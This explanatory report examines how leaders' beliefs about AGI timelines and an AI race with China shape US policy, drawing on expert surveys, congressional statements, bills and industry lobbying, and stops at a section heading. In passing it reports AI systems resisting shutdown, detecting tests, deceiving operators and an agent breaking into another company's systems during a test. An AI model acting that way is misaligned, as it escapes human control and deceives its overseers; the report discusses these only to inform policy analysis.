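# How political leaders' doubts about AGI and belief in an AI race shape policy

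## Two beliefs about AI and why they matter for policy

Governments make policy on artificial intelligence (AI) without knowing what the technology will become, so their leaders have to rely on beliefs. Two beliefs matter most. The first is about how powerful AI will get, and how soon. The second is about whether states are racing one another for AI leadership, and what the winner would gain. These beliefs help determine how far leaders regulate AI companies, which chips they let a rival buy, how much public money they spend and whether they negotiate with Beijing. For example, a president who expects AI to be smarter than any person within two years has reasons for haste or alarm that don't apply to a president who expects better office software.

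Speeches often run the two beliefs together. They are separate claims, and a person can hold either without the other.

### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. There is no agreed test for it, and writers differ even on which people to compare it with. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, use the most competent humans. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from CNAS, a Washington think tank that works on defence, requires only human levels of performance on a wide variety of tasks, a much easier standard. A few researchers say AGI has already arrived while others think it is decades away, partly because they define it differently. The term "AGI sceptic" also has several meanings. It covers people who think AGI is impossible, people who think it is distant,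 and people who think the idea is too ill-defined to guide policy, even if they accept the forecasts.

Superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. ("Super Intelligence", the US administration's official name for AI since September 2026, refers to all AI, whatever its ability.) The fastest route to ASI that people imagine is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research faster. The loop could also include designing and making chips. Doubters reply that even brilliant ideas must pass through procurement, production and everyday practice. Diffusion, the spread of AI into ordinary use across an economy, government or army, happens only as fast as institutions change.

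Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Even without malice or consciousness, a capable system with a badly specified goal could harm people as a by-product of pursuing it, and would have reason to resist a shutdown that prevented it from succeeding. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) also describes a more gradual route, in which organisations hand over one decision after another because they fear falling behind less hesitant competitors. The idea now appears in official literature. The experts behind the International AI Safety Report list possible loss of control as a malfunction risk, alongside ordinary unreliability, according to IISD's summary, *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*.

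As of December 2026, the strongest AI systems work as agents. Given a goal, they plan, write and run code, check the result and continue. Amadori and colleagues cite measurements by METR, a group that tests AI, in which systems went from completing 30-second tasks in March 2023 to 15-minute tasks in February 2025. The best agents now often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Rendall and colleagues note that coding agents have a crucial role in building the next AI systems. Frontier models can often detect when they are being tested. A system that excels at a hard task may still fail at a simpler one.

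Most predictions of AI progress have been too slow. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, and only slightly. *The AI Balance of Power* (Segal) reports that many of those leaders think superintelligence could arrive within three to five years if performance keeps rising predictably with model size, data and computing power. By November 2026, some experts thought superintelligence might arrive as soon as the following year, according to *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026). Past underestimates do not establish that AGI is near, but they make a confident prediction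 of a plateau harder to defend than it was in early 2025.

### Four positions

Sullivan and Feldman (2026) argue in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that debates about AI policy rest on hidden assumptions. Jake Sullivan was President Biden's national security adviser. The essay separates three questions: whether AI is heading for superintelligence or for something "bounded and jagged", whether China is racing for the frontier, and whether a rival can easily copy a breakthrough. It then works through the eight combinations of answers. The first two questions alone give four positions, which are enough for most political argument.

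The most drastic policies come from people who think that AGI is near and that nations are racing to build it. Webster (2025), in *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power*, calls them sprinters. He counts Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk and part of the US national security community among them. If they are right, Washington should build data centres and power plants as fast as it can, hoard advanced chips, and use export controls (legal limits on selling technology abroad) to keep them from China. It should also delay other weapons programmes, perhaps a new fighter or attack submarine, to pay for this. Rules that slow American companies would seem to help China. In 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

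Other people accept the forecast but oppose racing. Rendall and colleagues give three reasons. The United States might lose. The contest might start a war, by speeding up the automation of nuclear decisions or by making one power fear that the other is about to pull ahead for good. And companies and governments in a hurry might build something that nobody can control, in which case it would not matter much who built it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also oppose racing. This view leads to stricter safety rules at home, cooperation with China on safety and, at the extreme, an agreement by both sides to limit development. People can hold it without believing that both countries are already racing. Rendall and colleagues write that a race narrative has taken hold in the United States, while China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

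People who doubt AGI can also see a serious contest for markets, factories and military use. Webster's marathoners expect AI to reshape one industry after another without producing AGI by 2030, or possibly ever. In August 2025, Webster thought this was the dominant view among experts in both countries. It favours slower, broader policies: helping firms and agencies adopt AI, putting the running of existing models ahead of training bigger ones, expanding the electricity grid, and drawing on allied and Indian talent. RAND, an American research institute, likewise recommends preparing for a "diffusion marathon" in *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025). Safety can be an advantage in this kind of contest. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) defines the prize as net benefits, meaning the gains from AI minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption,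 so a country that manages risk well moves ahead. Some specialists think Beijing sees the contest this way too. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers want AI as a powerful general-purpose technology and are not aiming at AGI.

The remaining group doubts AGI and sees no real AI race. An opinion piece in Asia Times compares AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine, which changed the world as they spread, without a single moment of breakthrough. Sceptics such as Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and Gary Marcus warn that treating AI as a moonshot misallocates capital. On this view, a government should buy AI where it is clearly useful and refuse to fund a rush to AGI. Someone can hold this view without wanting less regulation. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* argues that attention to hypothetical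 future systems has distracted regulators from labour protection and algorithmic surveillance, where people are already being harmed. Someone can also doubt the AI race and still believe in the rivalry with China. The sceptics in Webster's account, for example, would spend the money on ships and missiles.

These positions are simplified types, and real authors don't fit them neatly. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the country resilient enough to avoid disaster on whatever path AI takes, rather than trying to win the race or slow it. The two beliefs also influence each other, though neither entails the other. Sullivan and Feldman expect that if the United States reached superintelligence while China was holding back, China "would likely flip into racing mode overnight". Perry World House and RAND's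 *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) similarly predicts that the race will intensify as AGI comes closer. A leader who changes her mind about the technology may therefore also have to reconsider how her rivals will act.

### A competition or a finish line

"Race" has two meanings in these debates. One is an ordinary competition for leadership, in which countries vie for advantage in AI as they do in aircraft or medicines. The leader gains money and some military power, but a country that falls behind can recover. The other, much stronger idea is a race with a finish line, in which the first to reach AGI wins a lasting, perhaps unbeatable, advantage. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin attributes to Washington both this stronger idea and the policy it implies of maximum acceleration at home and maximum denial of chips and technology to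 China.

Amadori and colleagues set out the reasoning behind the finish line. Once AI does most AI research, progress depends on how good a competitor's existing AI is, so a small lead grows. The leader uses its better AI to develop new weapons and defences, including some that might defeat a nuclear deterrent. It then uses, or threatens to use, that superiority to shut down every other AI programme.

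The argument depends on its last step, which is easy to overlook. Suppose that two countries' AI doubles in ability every six months and that one country is six months ahead. The leader is always twice as capable, and the absolute gap keeps widening, yet the follower always reaches the leader's present level six months later. The lead becomes permanent only if the leader does something with those six months, or if the follower cannot keep improving at the same rate. Critics of the race agree. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) say that lasting victory would require disabling the competitor for good, by conquest, destruction or a credible threat of annihilation, and that anyone who wants this should say so openly.

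Arbel and Tokson also doubt that a lead would last long enough to use. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, and said little about its methods. The release still showed competitors that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Arbel and Tokson concede that recursive self-improvement could produce a durable lead, but they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to slow it. Long leads are possible in other technologies, such as the most advanced chip-making machines and stealth aircraft, which have stayed in few hands for decades, but these depend on factories and craft knowledge that are harder to copy than software.

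The o1 episode is good evidence against a lasting commercial lead. It is weaker evidence about a world in which AI does its own research, because four months might be a long time there. But a state would still have to turn a technical lead into power. CNAS argues that this would require applying AGI to valuable tasks at a bearable cost, and that the attempt could sometimes fail. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against ASI.

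Official language mixes the two meanings. The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 compares AI to the space race, which had a clear endpoint in the Moon landing. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* describes a government that treats AI as a contest with "a single finish line and a single victor". Yet the plan's opening also says that whoever has "the largest AI ecosystem" will set global standards and reap economic and military benefits, which is a claim about market share that doesn't depend on AGI. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) concluded that the contest had "no clear prize or finish line".

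### Belief, statement and policy

A leader's beliefs, a leader's statements and a government's policies are different things, but writers on AI policy regularly use one as proof of another. President Trump's statement that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and his order rescinding President Biden's safety reporting requirements for AI companies are both consistent with a sincere belief in a race with a finish line. They are also consistent with a belief in ordinary competition, or with a dislike of regulation that talk of a race helps justify. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how arms-race language has helped the case against AI rules in Washington, but leaves open who believes in the race.

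Policies are ambiguous evidence of what leaders believe, because different beliefs can lead to the same policy. Someone who believes in a race to AGI wants chip controls to keep China from building it, while someone who expects no AGI at all may want them to keep Chinese weapons a few years behind. Statements are imperfect evidence too, because speakers may tailor them to their audiences. American AI executives gain investment and lighter rules by predicting AGI and warning about China. According to Webster, Chinese technologists have reason to keep quiet even if they privately expect AGI, because the Communist Party sees it as potentially destabilising. Statements can also have effects whether or not anyone believes them, so *An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2018) assessed the risks of the race narrative as well as those of an actual race.

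Beijing's views are harder to determine because its internal deliberations are closed. Scholars infer its intent from public messaging and successive revisions of rules. In April 2025 President Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, that AI was a "strategic technology", and warned of its "unprecedented risks and challenges". His remarks can be read as evidence that China is racing to develop AI or that it is regulating AI cautiously.

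Private records can settle some of these questions, though usually only long afterwards. In *The Operational Code of John F. Kennedy During the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Marfleet (2000) used newly available sources to compare Kennedy's public and private words, and found evidence that Kennedy was belligerent in private at the start of the crisis. Historians don't yet have a comparable record for Trump or Xi on AI.

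## What officials and legislators say they believe

Presidents and prime ministers don't answer surveys about AGI, so the closest substitutes are anonymous surveys of their advisers and collections of legislators' public statements. Officials who answer anonymously have little reason to tailor their answers to an audience, but they volunteer, so they may not be representative of their colleagues. Public statements are available for most members of a legislature, but members choose what to say and when to stay silent.

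### National security officials

The most detailed survey is *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank. Between 30 April and 15 July 2026, IST asked 111 people with experience of US national security more than 70 questions. Of these people, 87% worked or had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service. They included former under secretaries, retired generals and former senior directors from the National Security Council.

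Most of them expected AGI soon. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues defined "AGI-like" systems as having human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains, which is stricter than the usual definition. Each respondent gave a best guess for the year such systems would appear, and an early and a late date. The median best guess was 2032, and 80% of respondents expected AGI by 2035. The median date for superintelligence was 2038, although 20 respondents said AI would never advance from AGI to superintelligence. The exact years are only a rough guide, because 17 respondents put their three dates in an impossible order, and some of them probably misread the question or hurried through it.

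The respondents also took loss of control seriously, but they disagreed widely about how likely it was. Their median probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%. They split evenly on whether reliable warning signs would precede AGI. Mauro (2026) reports in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* that Mariami Tkeshelashvili, speaking at the launch event, called respondents "very confident" that AI would escape human control within a decade, but a median of 33% does not support that description.

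Some of the disagreement may come from the wording. "Outside human control" could mean one AI agent briefly escaping a test, or humanity no longer being able to switch off its AI systems. A more concrete question produced much lower numbers. Only 26% of respondents saw a chance of 10% or more that AI would cause a catastrophe killing over 10 million people before 2050, and a majority put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1%. Many of these officials evidently think that people could lose control of some AI systems without mass death.

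IST gave most prominence to comparing the risk respondents expected with the risk they would tolerate. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked how much catastrophic risk society should accept in exchange for the benefits of leading in AI. About 35% of respondents chose a figure below 1%, 26% chose 5% or more, and 24% were too uncertain to choose. When the researchers compared each person's limit with that person's own estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 2050, they found that 61% put the risk at or above their limit.

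The report's foreword wrongly describes this as the view of "a majority of respondents". Only 56 of the 111 respondents gave concrete answers to both questions, so 61% is about 34 people, or fewer than a third of the sample. About 25 of them placed the risk in a higher band than their limit. The other nine placed both in the same band, so their answers don't show which was greater. It is still striking that about 25 experienced people think their country is running a risk they consider unacceptable, but they don't represent the American security establishment as a whole.

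Respondents' policy preferences were milder than their forecasts might suggest. On the speed of AI development versus safety, 38% wanted a balance, 32% favoured safety and 29% favoured speed. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues read this as a slight tilt towards caution, but the three-point gap between safety and speed is about three people. Opinion was clearer on what kind of AI to build, with only 10% giving priority to systems that are both general-purpose and highly autonomous, which is roughly what the leading AI companies are trying to make. A majority (54%) expected AI to increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China, and 61% wanted Washington to pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons. Yet respondents rated international coordination lowest among ways of preventing an AI catastrophe, and testing highest.

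So a group that mostly expects AGI within about six years does not, on the whole, want either a sprint or a halt.

A few respondents rejected the questions themselves. One wrote that AGI and ASI were not "useful constructs to inform policy", and others accused companies of bending the definitions to attract investment. Other respondents complained that their colleagues were too sceptical. One wrote that the national security enterprise "does not yet feel the AGI". If that is true, the survey's respondents take AGI more seriously than their colleagues do, and their median date is earlier than the one their colleagues would give.

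IST's recruitment probably favored people already interested in AI. It sent 350 invitations through its professional networks, asked participants to suggest others, and offered $150 for a completed survey. More than 93% of those who took part had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the sample may contain too many people who regard AI as an important issue. The Future of Life Institute, the project's funder and partner, hosts an October 2025 statement that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely. IST says its funders do not determine its conclusions. The 2032 figure is most safely read as the median guess of American security specialists who were already interested in AI.

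However, the same officials might well give higher numbers today. The survey closed on 15 July 2026, six days before OpenAI disclosed that one of its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute reported incidents of their own within the next two weeks. On the narrow reading of the question, AI had now operated outside human control.

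### Foreign policy experts and local politicians

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank and membership organisation, ran its own survey over many of the same weeks, from 30 April to 16 June 2026. Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports 362 responses, 237 of them covering every section. CFR recruited respondents by emailing its members and a network of partner institutes abroad. Its questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, lists the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation as a supporter. Of the respondents who gave details about themselves, 84% were based in North America, 41% were 65 or older and only 12% worked for a national government. The survey therefore reflects the views of people who write about foreign policy and used to run it more than the views of those who run it now.

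Brandt and Segal asked how many actors would be able to build frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day, in 2035, rather than when AGI would arrive. Respondents answered on a slider from "two to three actors" to "dozens". They split into two camps, with 46% on the side of concentration, 54% on the side of wide distribution and only 10% near the middle. In a companion piece, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal suggest that the concentration camp expects progress to keep depending on enormous amounts of data and computing power, which few can afford, while the distribution camp expects a breakthrough that makes frontier AI cheap.

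If dozens of states and companies can build frontier AI in 2035, probably no country will have won a lasting advantage by then. More than half of the respondents expect AI to be that widespread, which fits badly with the idea of a race with a finish line. The others needn't believe in a finish line either, since two or three leading actors could easily include both American and Chinese ones. Respondents aged 35 to 49 were much more likely to expect concentration (61%) than those aged 65 and over (32%).

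They agreed much more about government. Over 80% expected the world's AI rules to be more fragmented than coherent in 2035, and only 5% thought domestic institutions were keeping pace with AI. More than 70% thought a serious accident would make governance more coherent, and more than 70% expected the same of a binding treaty. The full results therefore don't support the claim in Brandt and Segal's summary that an accident is "the most likely trigger for change", since respondents were judging what an accident would do, not whether it was the likeliest way for change to happen.

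Local politicians are easier to sample at random. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 elected county, municipal and township officials in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023. CivicPulse, a non-profit that polls local officials, drew both samples at random. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74%, and the share who expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%. Support for regulation rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. Hatz and colleagues can't rule out causes other than ChatGPT's release, but the surveys show how far politicians' opinions of AI can move in a year.

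These figures are old, and the researchers didn't ask when officials expected AGI, but two of the results still help to interpret the newer surveys. Democrats and Republicans expected broadly similar effects from AI but wanted different policies. And 56% of the officials expected AI to make a great power war more likely, close to the share of IST's security specialists who expected it to raise the risk of US–China escalation. The questions differ, so the match may be a coincidence, but the worry clearly isn't confined to security specialists. More than half of the local officials also said they felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI.

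### Scoring every member of Congress

A cruder measure of federal legislators' views has much wider coverage. *What Washington Says About AGI*, a post on the internet forum LessWrong, describes an attempt to use AI to research every serving member of Congress. The author had Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, search the web for each member's public statements on AI and summarize them. A second model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, scored each summary on three scales: how "AGI-pilled" the member was (roughly, how seriously he or she took the prospect of AGI), how worried the member was about a risk to humanity as a whole, and how focused the member was on competition with China. On the China scale, 0 meant the member didn't mention China or thought it irrelevant, 50 meant China was one motive among several, and 100 meant it was the only one.

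When asked for a score, a language model assigns a probability to each number it might produce. The author averaged these numbers, weighted by their probabilities. For example, if GPT-4o gave a 60% probability to a score of 90 and a 40% probability to a score of 30, the member would receive 66. Averaging reduces the effect of chance compared with taking a single answer, but it doesn't correct for a vague scale or an unrepresentative set of quotes.

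The post identifies roughly 20 members of Congress as believers in AGI (the published list has 21 names, about 4% of the total). Claude found no substantial quotes on AI from another 151. Those 151 shouldn't be counted as AGI sceptics, because while some may doubt that AGI is possible, others may believe in it but see no electoral benefit in saying so, and many have probably never considered it. A low score is ambiguous for the same reason. The post shows that few legislators had declared a belief in AGI, but it provides very little evidence of how many doubted it.

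The author acknowledges that the data are noisy. A spot-check of the scores found them reasonable, but the author also found at least one small error in the quotes and did not run a second pass to verify the research. The work also appears to predate the incidents of summer 2026, after which more members began talking about AI. A commenter who works in politics warned that a legislator can express concern about a problem and then vote against every bill that addresses it. The labels are also rough. The post describes Elissa Slotkin, a Democratic senator from Michigan, as worried mostly about losing to China and not about safety. But Tkeshelashvili and colleagues note that in March 2026 she introduced a bill to restrict the Pentagon's use of AI in lethal force, domestic surveillance and nuclear weapons.

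Even so, belief in AGI wasn't partisan on this list. Of the 21 people, 11 were Democrats or independents who sit with them, and ten were Republicans. Their fears were much more partisan. Going by the post's own descriptions, ten of the 11 on the Democratic side worried at least somewhat about the technology's safety, compared with four of the ten Republicans. The other six Republicans, and Slotkin, worried mainly or only about losing a race with China. The numbers are tiny and the labels are noisy, but the pattern is similar to what Hatz and colleagues found among local officials, and it suggests that party loyalties shape what people who expect AGI want done about it.

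Most members who talked about AI mentioned China, and they came from both parties. The most conservative were the most likely to mention only China. Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, said that if America fell behind China, "all other risks will seem tame by comparison". Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, also takes AGI seriously, and he wants to ban superintelligence. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, often talks about China and has also co-sponsored a bill that would require AI companies to build in an off switch.

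### The June 2025 hearing

These differences appeared in June 2025, when the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing with a title ending "Why U.S. AI Must Lead". *Washington is waking up to AGI*, in the newsletter Transformer, described members as showing an awareness of AGI that would have been unthinkable a few months earlier. The blogger thezvi was less impressed, and reported in *Congress Asks Better Questions* that most of the discussion was about beating China. Both writers wanted Congress to take AGI seriously and picked out remarks about it, so their accounts are better evidence of what some members said than of the committee's general mood.

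One of the three witnesses, Mark Beall, told the committee that there were two races. The first was the familiar contest with China for economic and military advantage. The second was the race to superintelligence, which he described as humanity against time. Members drew very different conclusions from this:

- Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, said that the first country to reach ASI would probably become the superpower of the century and set the rules for everyone else. He then asked about a Manhattan Project for AI.
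- Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether loss of control by any state, "including our own", could create an independent AI that the whole world would have to contain.
- Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, wanted an international agreement like the Geneva Conventions to limit the most extreme uses.
- Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the committee's senior Democrat, said that neither American nor Chinese AI "should be released until we know it's safe".

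Torres described a race with a finish line, while Tokuda described a danger that would remain whoever won. They disagreed about whether the winner could control what it had built. Neither party nor belief in superintelligence explains the difference, since both were Democrats on the same committee, heard the same witnesses, and took superintelligence seriously.

Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, asked at the hearing whether safety slows AI development, a question on which much of the policy depends. Jack Clark of Anthropic replied that so far it had not, and compared AI to cars, which sell better with airbags. Thomas Mahnken, a defence strategist, answered that too much emphasis on safety could slow the United States down, and that China was having no equivalent conversation. Only members who believe Mahnken have to choose between safety and winning the race. Johnson said the testimony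 had probably "scared the hell out of" many of his colleagues, but that fear could reasonably have made them want either faster or slower development.

### Bills that name the danger

Writing a bill takes more work than asking questions at a hearing, and it forces sponsors to define what they are afraid of. At the June hearing, Krishnamoorthi said he was working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI to be aligned with human values and to comply with the laws that apply to people. As thezvi pointed out, nobody knows how to ensure either. The proposal also needs a legal test for AGI, and there is no agreed one. It seems not to have advanced. LaCasse's September 2026 overview of AI safety proposals in Congress, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, doesn't mention it.

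On 29 September 2025, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), which would create a programme in the Department of Energy to test advanced AI. The bill covers any system trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, according to the bill-tracking site CongressDocket. Officials can apply that threshold without agreeing on what intelligence is, although developers may find ways to build dangerous systems with less computing.

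The bill lists the "adverse AI incidents" that the tests should look for, including loss of control, use of AI as a weapon by foreign adversaries, threats to critical infrastructure and "scheming behavior", such as deceiving human operators or hiding abilities. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, the department would have 360 days to send Congress a plan for a permanent system, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The two sponsors needn't share a philosophy to agree on this. Hawley has said that "Americanism and the transhumanist revolution cannot coexist", a cultural objection that few Democrats would put that way.

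Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, went much further on 23 September 2026, proposing a bill to ban AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or can destroy humanity (Roll Call, *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, and require the government to seek international agreements against superintelligence. Casar said the pause would not apply to all AI.

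The clause banning systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics" may be the most consequential. These characteristics include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that AI had already deceived its human operators in the incidents of July and August 2026. Read literally, the clause might therefore cover models that companies already sell, although the bill's sponsors present it as aimed at a future danger. Much would depend on how a new department interpreted "capacity".

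Other proposals address control of AI without using the word superintelligence. Moran's bill with Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, would require a "kill switch" that a person can activate. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to introduce a kill switch bill in the Senate, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026). A legislator can support a kill switch while thinking that AGI is decades away, since the summer's incidents involved ordinary commercial models. This makes it easier to build a coalition around loss of control than around AGI.

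The same incidents were an early test of the prediction by CFR's respondents that an accident would improve governance. They did change the debate. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that by mid-September, Hawley and Blumenthal were citing "rogue AI agent swarms" in a letter demanding a vote on their year-old bill. Warnings from current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had also revived older proposals. A group including Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar was negotiating a bipartisan safety bill. LaCasse cites reporting that the main spur was the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who had warned that the race to build self-improving AI might end in human extinction.

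Lawmakers agreed that something was wrong but not on a remedy. Nix (2026), in *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington*, found little common ground among them. The House Speaker, Mike Johnson, warned against smothering American innovation and signalled that the House would not act before the November election. The Cruz–Klobuchar talks had also stalled by 29 September, and both senators told Everett and Gold (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*) that their committee would not act before the election. Cruz said he was frustrated and that any committee vote would have to wait for the weeks between the election and the new Congress.

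In December 2026, Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) described AI bills, including kill switch bills, as still in committee, and members were already previewing their plans for the next Congress. Any bill that has not passed when that Congress convenes in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

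## Who persuades leaders, and how

Few presidents or legislators have time to study AI, so they rely on people who do, some of whom are also trying to sell them something. These people include company executives, investors, advisers, think tanks and sometimes essayists.

### What companies said about China, and what they wanted

In July 2017 China's government announced that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. That year, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which cites the New Yorker, Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, when the Senate questioned Mark Zuckerberg about Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that had harvested Facebook users' data, he warned that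 restricting work on technologies such as facial recognition would make American companies "fall behind Chinese competitors".

By 2025 the appeal to China was routine. Transformer describes what several companies wanted when they made it:

- Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI, wanted more military spending on AI, and won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, ran a full-page advertisement in the Washington Post telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". It linked to a five-point plan.
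- Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, wanted California to reject SB 1047, a 2024 bill requiring companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The firm paid for a website which warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".
- OpenAI wanted faster construction of data centres, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules for training data. Its submission on the AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and brought it into every proposal.
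- Anthropic wanted tighter export controls on chips, and warned that China could overtake the United States economically and militarily if it built powerful AI first.
- Nvidia, which designs most of those chips, wanted looser controls. It argued that America "wins" by "sharing our technologies with the world".

Anthropic and Nvidia both appealed to winning the AI race, but they asked for opposite policies on chip sales to China because they disagree about what winning means. Anthropic thinks it means reaching AGI first and argues that the sales would help a rival do so, while Nvidia wants the world to run on American technology and argues that refusing to sell gives customers away. Doubt about AGI therefore has commercial backers too. Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser and former partner at Andreessen Horowitz, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively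 proven wrong".

Marc Andreessen, the firm's co-founder, thought the appeals worked. Before Trump's second term he said that policymakers who favoured regulating AI changed their position when he brought up China, according to Responsible Statecraft. A journalist who covers AI policy told the same outlet that experienced lobbyists talk about China "because it works". But Andreessen was describing his own success, and lobbyists can misjudge what persuades people. The Californian campaign got the result it wanted when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, but his main stated objection was that the bill regulated models by their size instead of by how people used them.

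### Access to presidents

The heads of the largest AI companies can speak to presidents directly. On 17 June 2026 the G7 leaders held a working lunch with them at Évian-les-Bains in France. Trump sat between Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and President Macron of France sat beside Dario Amodei. Kirton (2026), in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*, counts only one earlier summit at which G7 leaders formally met business figures, when they met internet executives in 2011.

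The lunch was private, but Axios' *New global order* (2026) confirmed some of what the three said. Hassabis told the leaders that they were "standing in the foothills of the singularity", the point at which AI's progress outruns human understanding. Altman told them not to "cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine". All three urged the democracies to work together to keep their lead in AI. At a single lunch, then, people building AI told the leaders both that transformative AI was close and that their side had to stay ahead.

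Amodei and Hassabis also called for a US-led coalition to set international standards (Constantin, *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, 2026). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said that agreeing standards would help countries keep their access to frontier models, which OpenAI sells (Axios, *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules*, 2026). The lunch produced no binding commitments. Trump said afterwards that AI was "both great and could be bad" and that the United States was leading China. He had been talking about leading China for well over a year, so little of that message can be attributed to the executives.

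Zuckerberg had a more tangible success in September. *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026), citing reporting by Semafor and Politico, traces the White House accord on "Super Intelligence" to his conversation with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for Xi Jinping. Zuckerberg then talked to Nvidia's Jensen Huang and circulated a draft. Huang rallied other executives, administration officials helped shape the text, and Trump signed it on 29 September. The one-page accord calls for four layers of safety controls at AI companies but sets no penalties or deadlines. Zuckerberg had largely written the terms for his own industry, and the timing helped him. *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (Hindustan Times, 2026) had reported two weeks earlier that senior officials were already meeting almost daily to discuss guardrails.

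Ideas also enter government in the heads of the people it hires. Several of those behind President Biden's export controls of October 2022 had worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington. Jason Matheny, one of them, had earlier studied existential risk at Oxford and served on the National Security Commission on AI. That commission, under Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, had called in 2021 for tighter controls on chip-making equipment and a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, funded the research centre, and also a fellowship that placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. (Transformer, which sets out these links, discloses that the same foundation is its own main funder.)

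Trump drew his advisers from a different network. David Sacks, his AI adviser until 2026, had invested in several AI companies, and Michael Kratsios came from Scale AI. But a president who already dislikes regulation will tend to choose advisers who agree, so it is hard to tell from an appointment who persuaded whom.

### The commission's Manhattan Project

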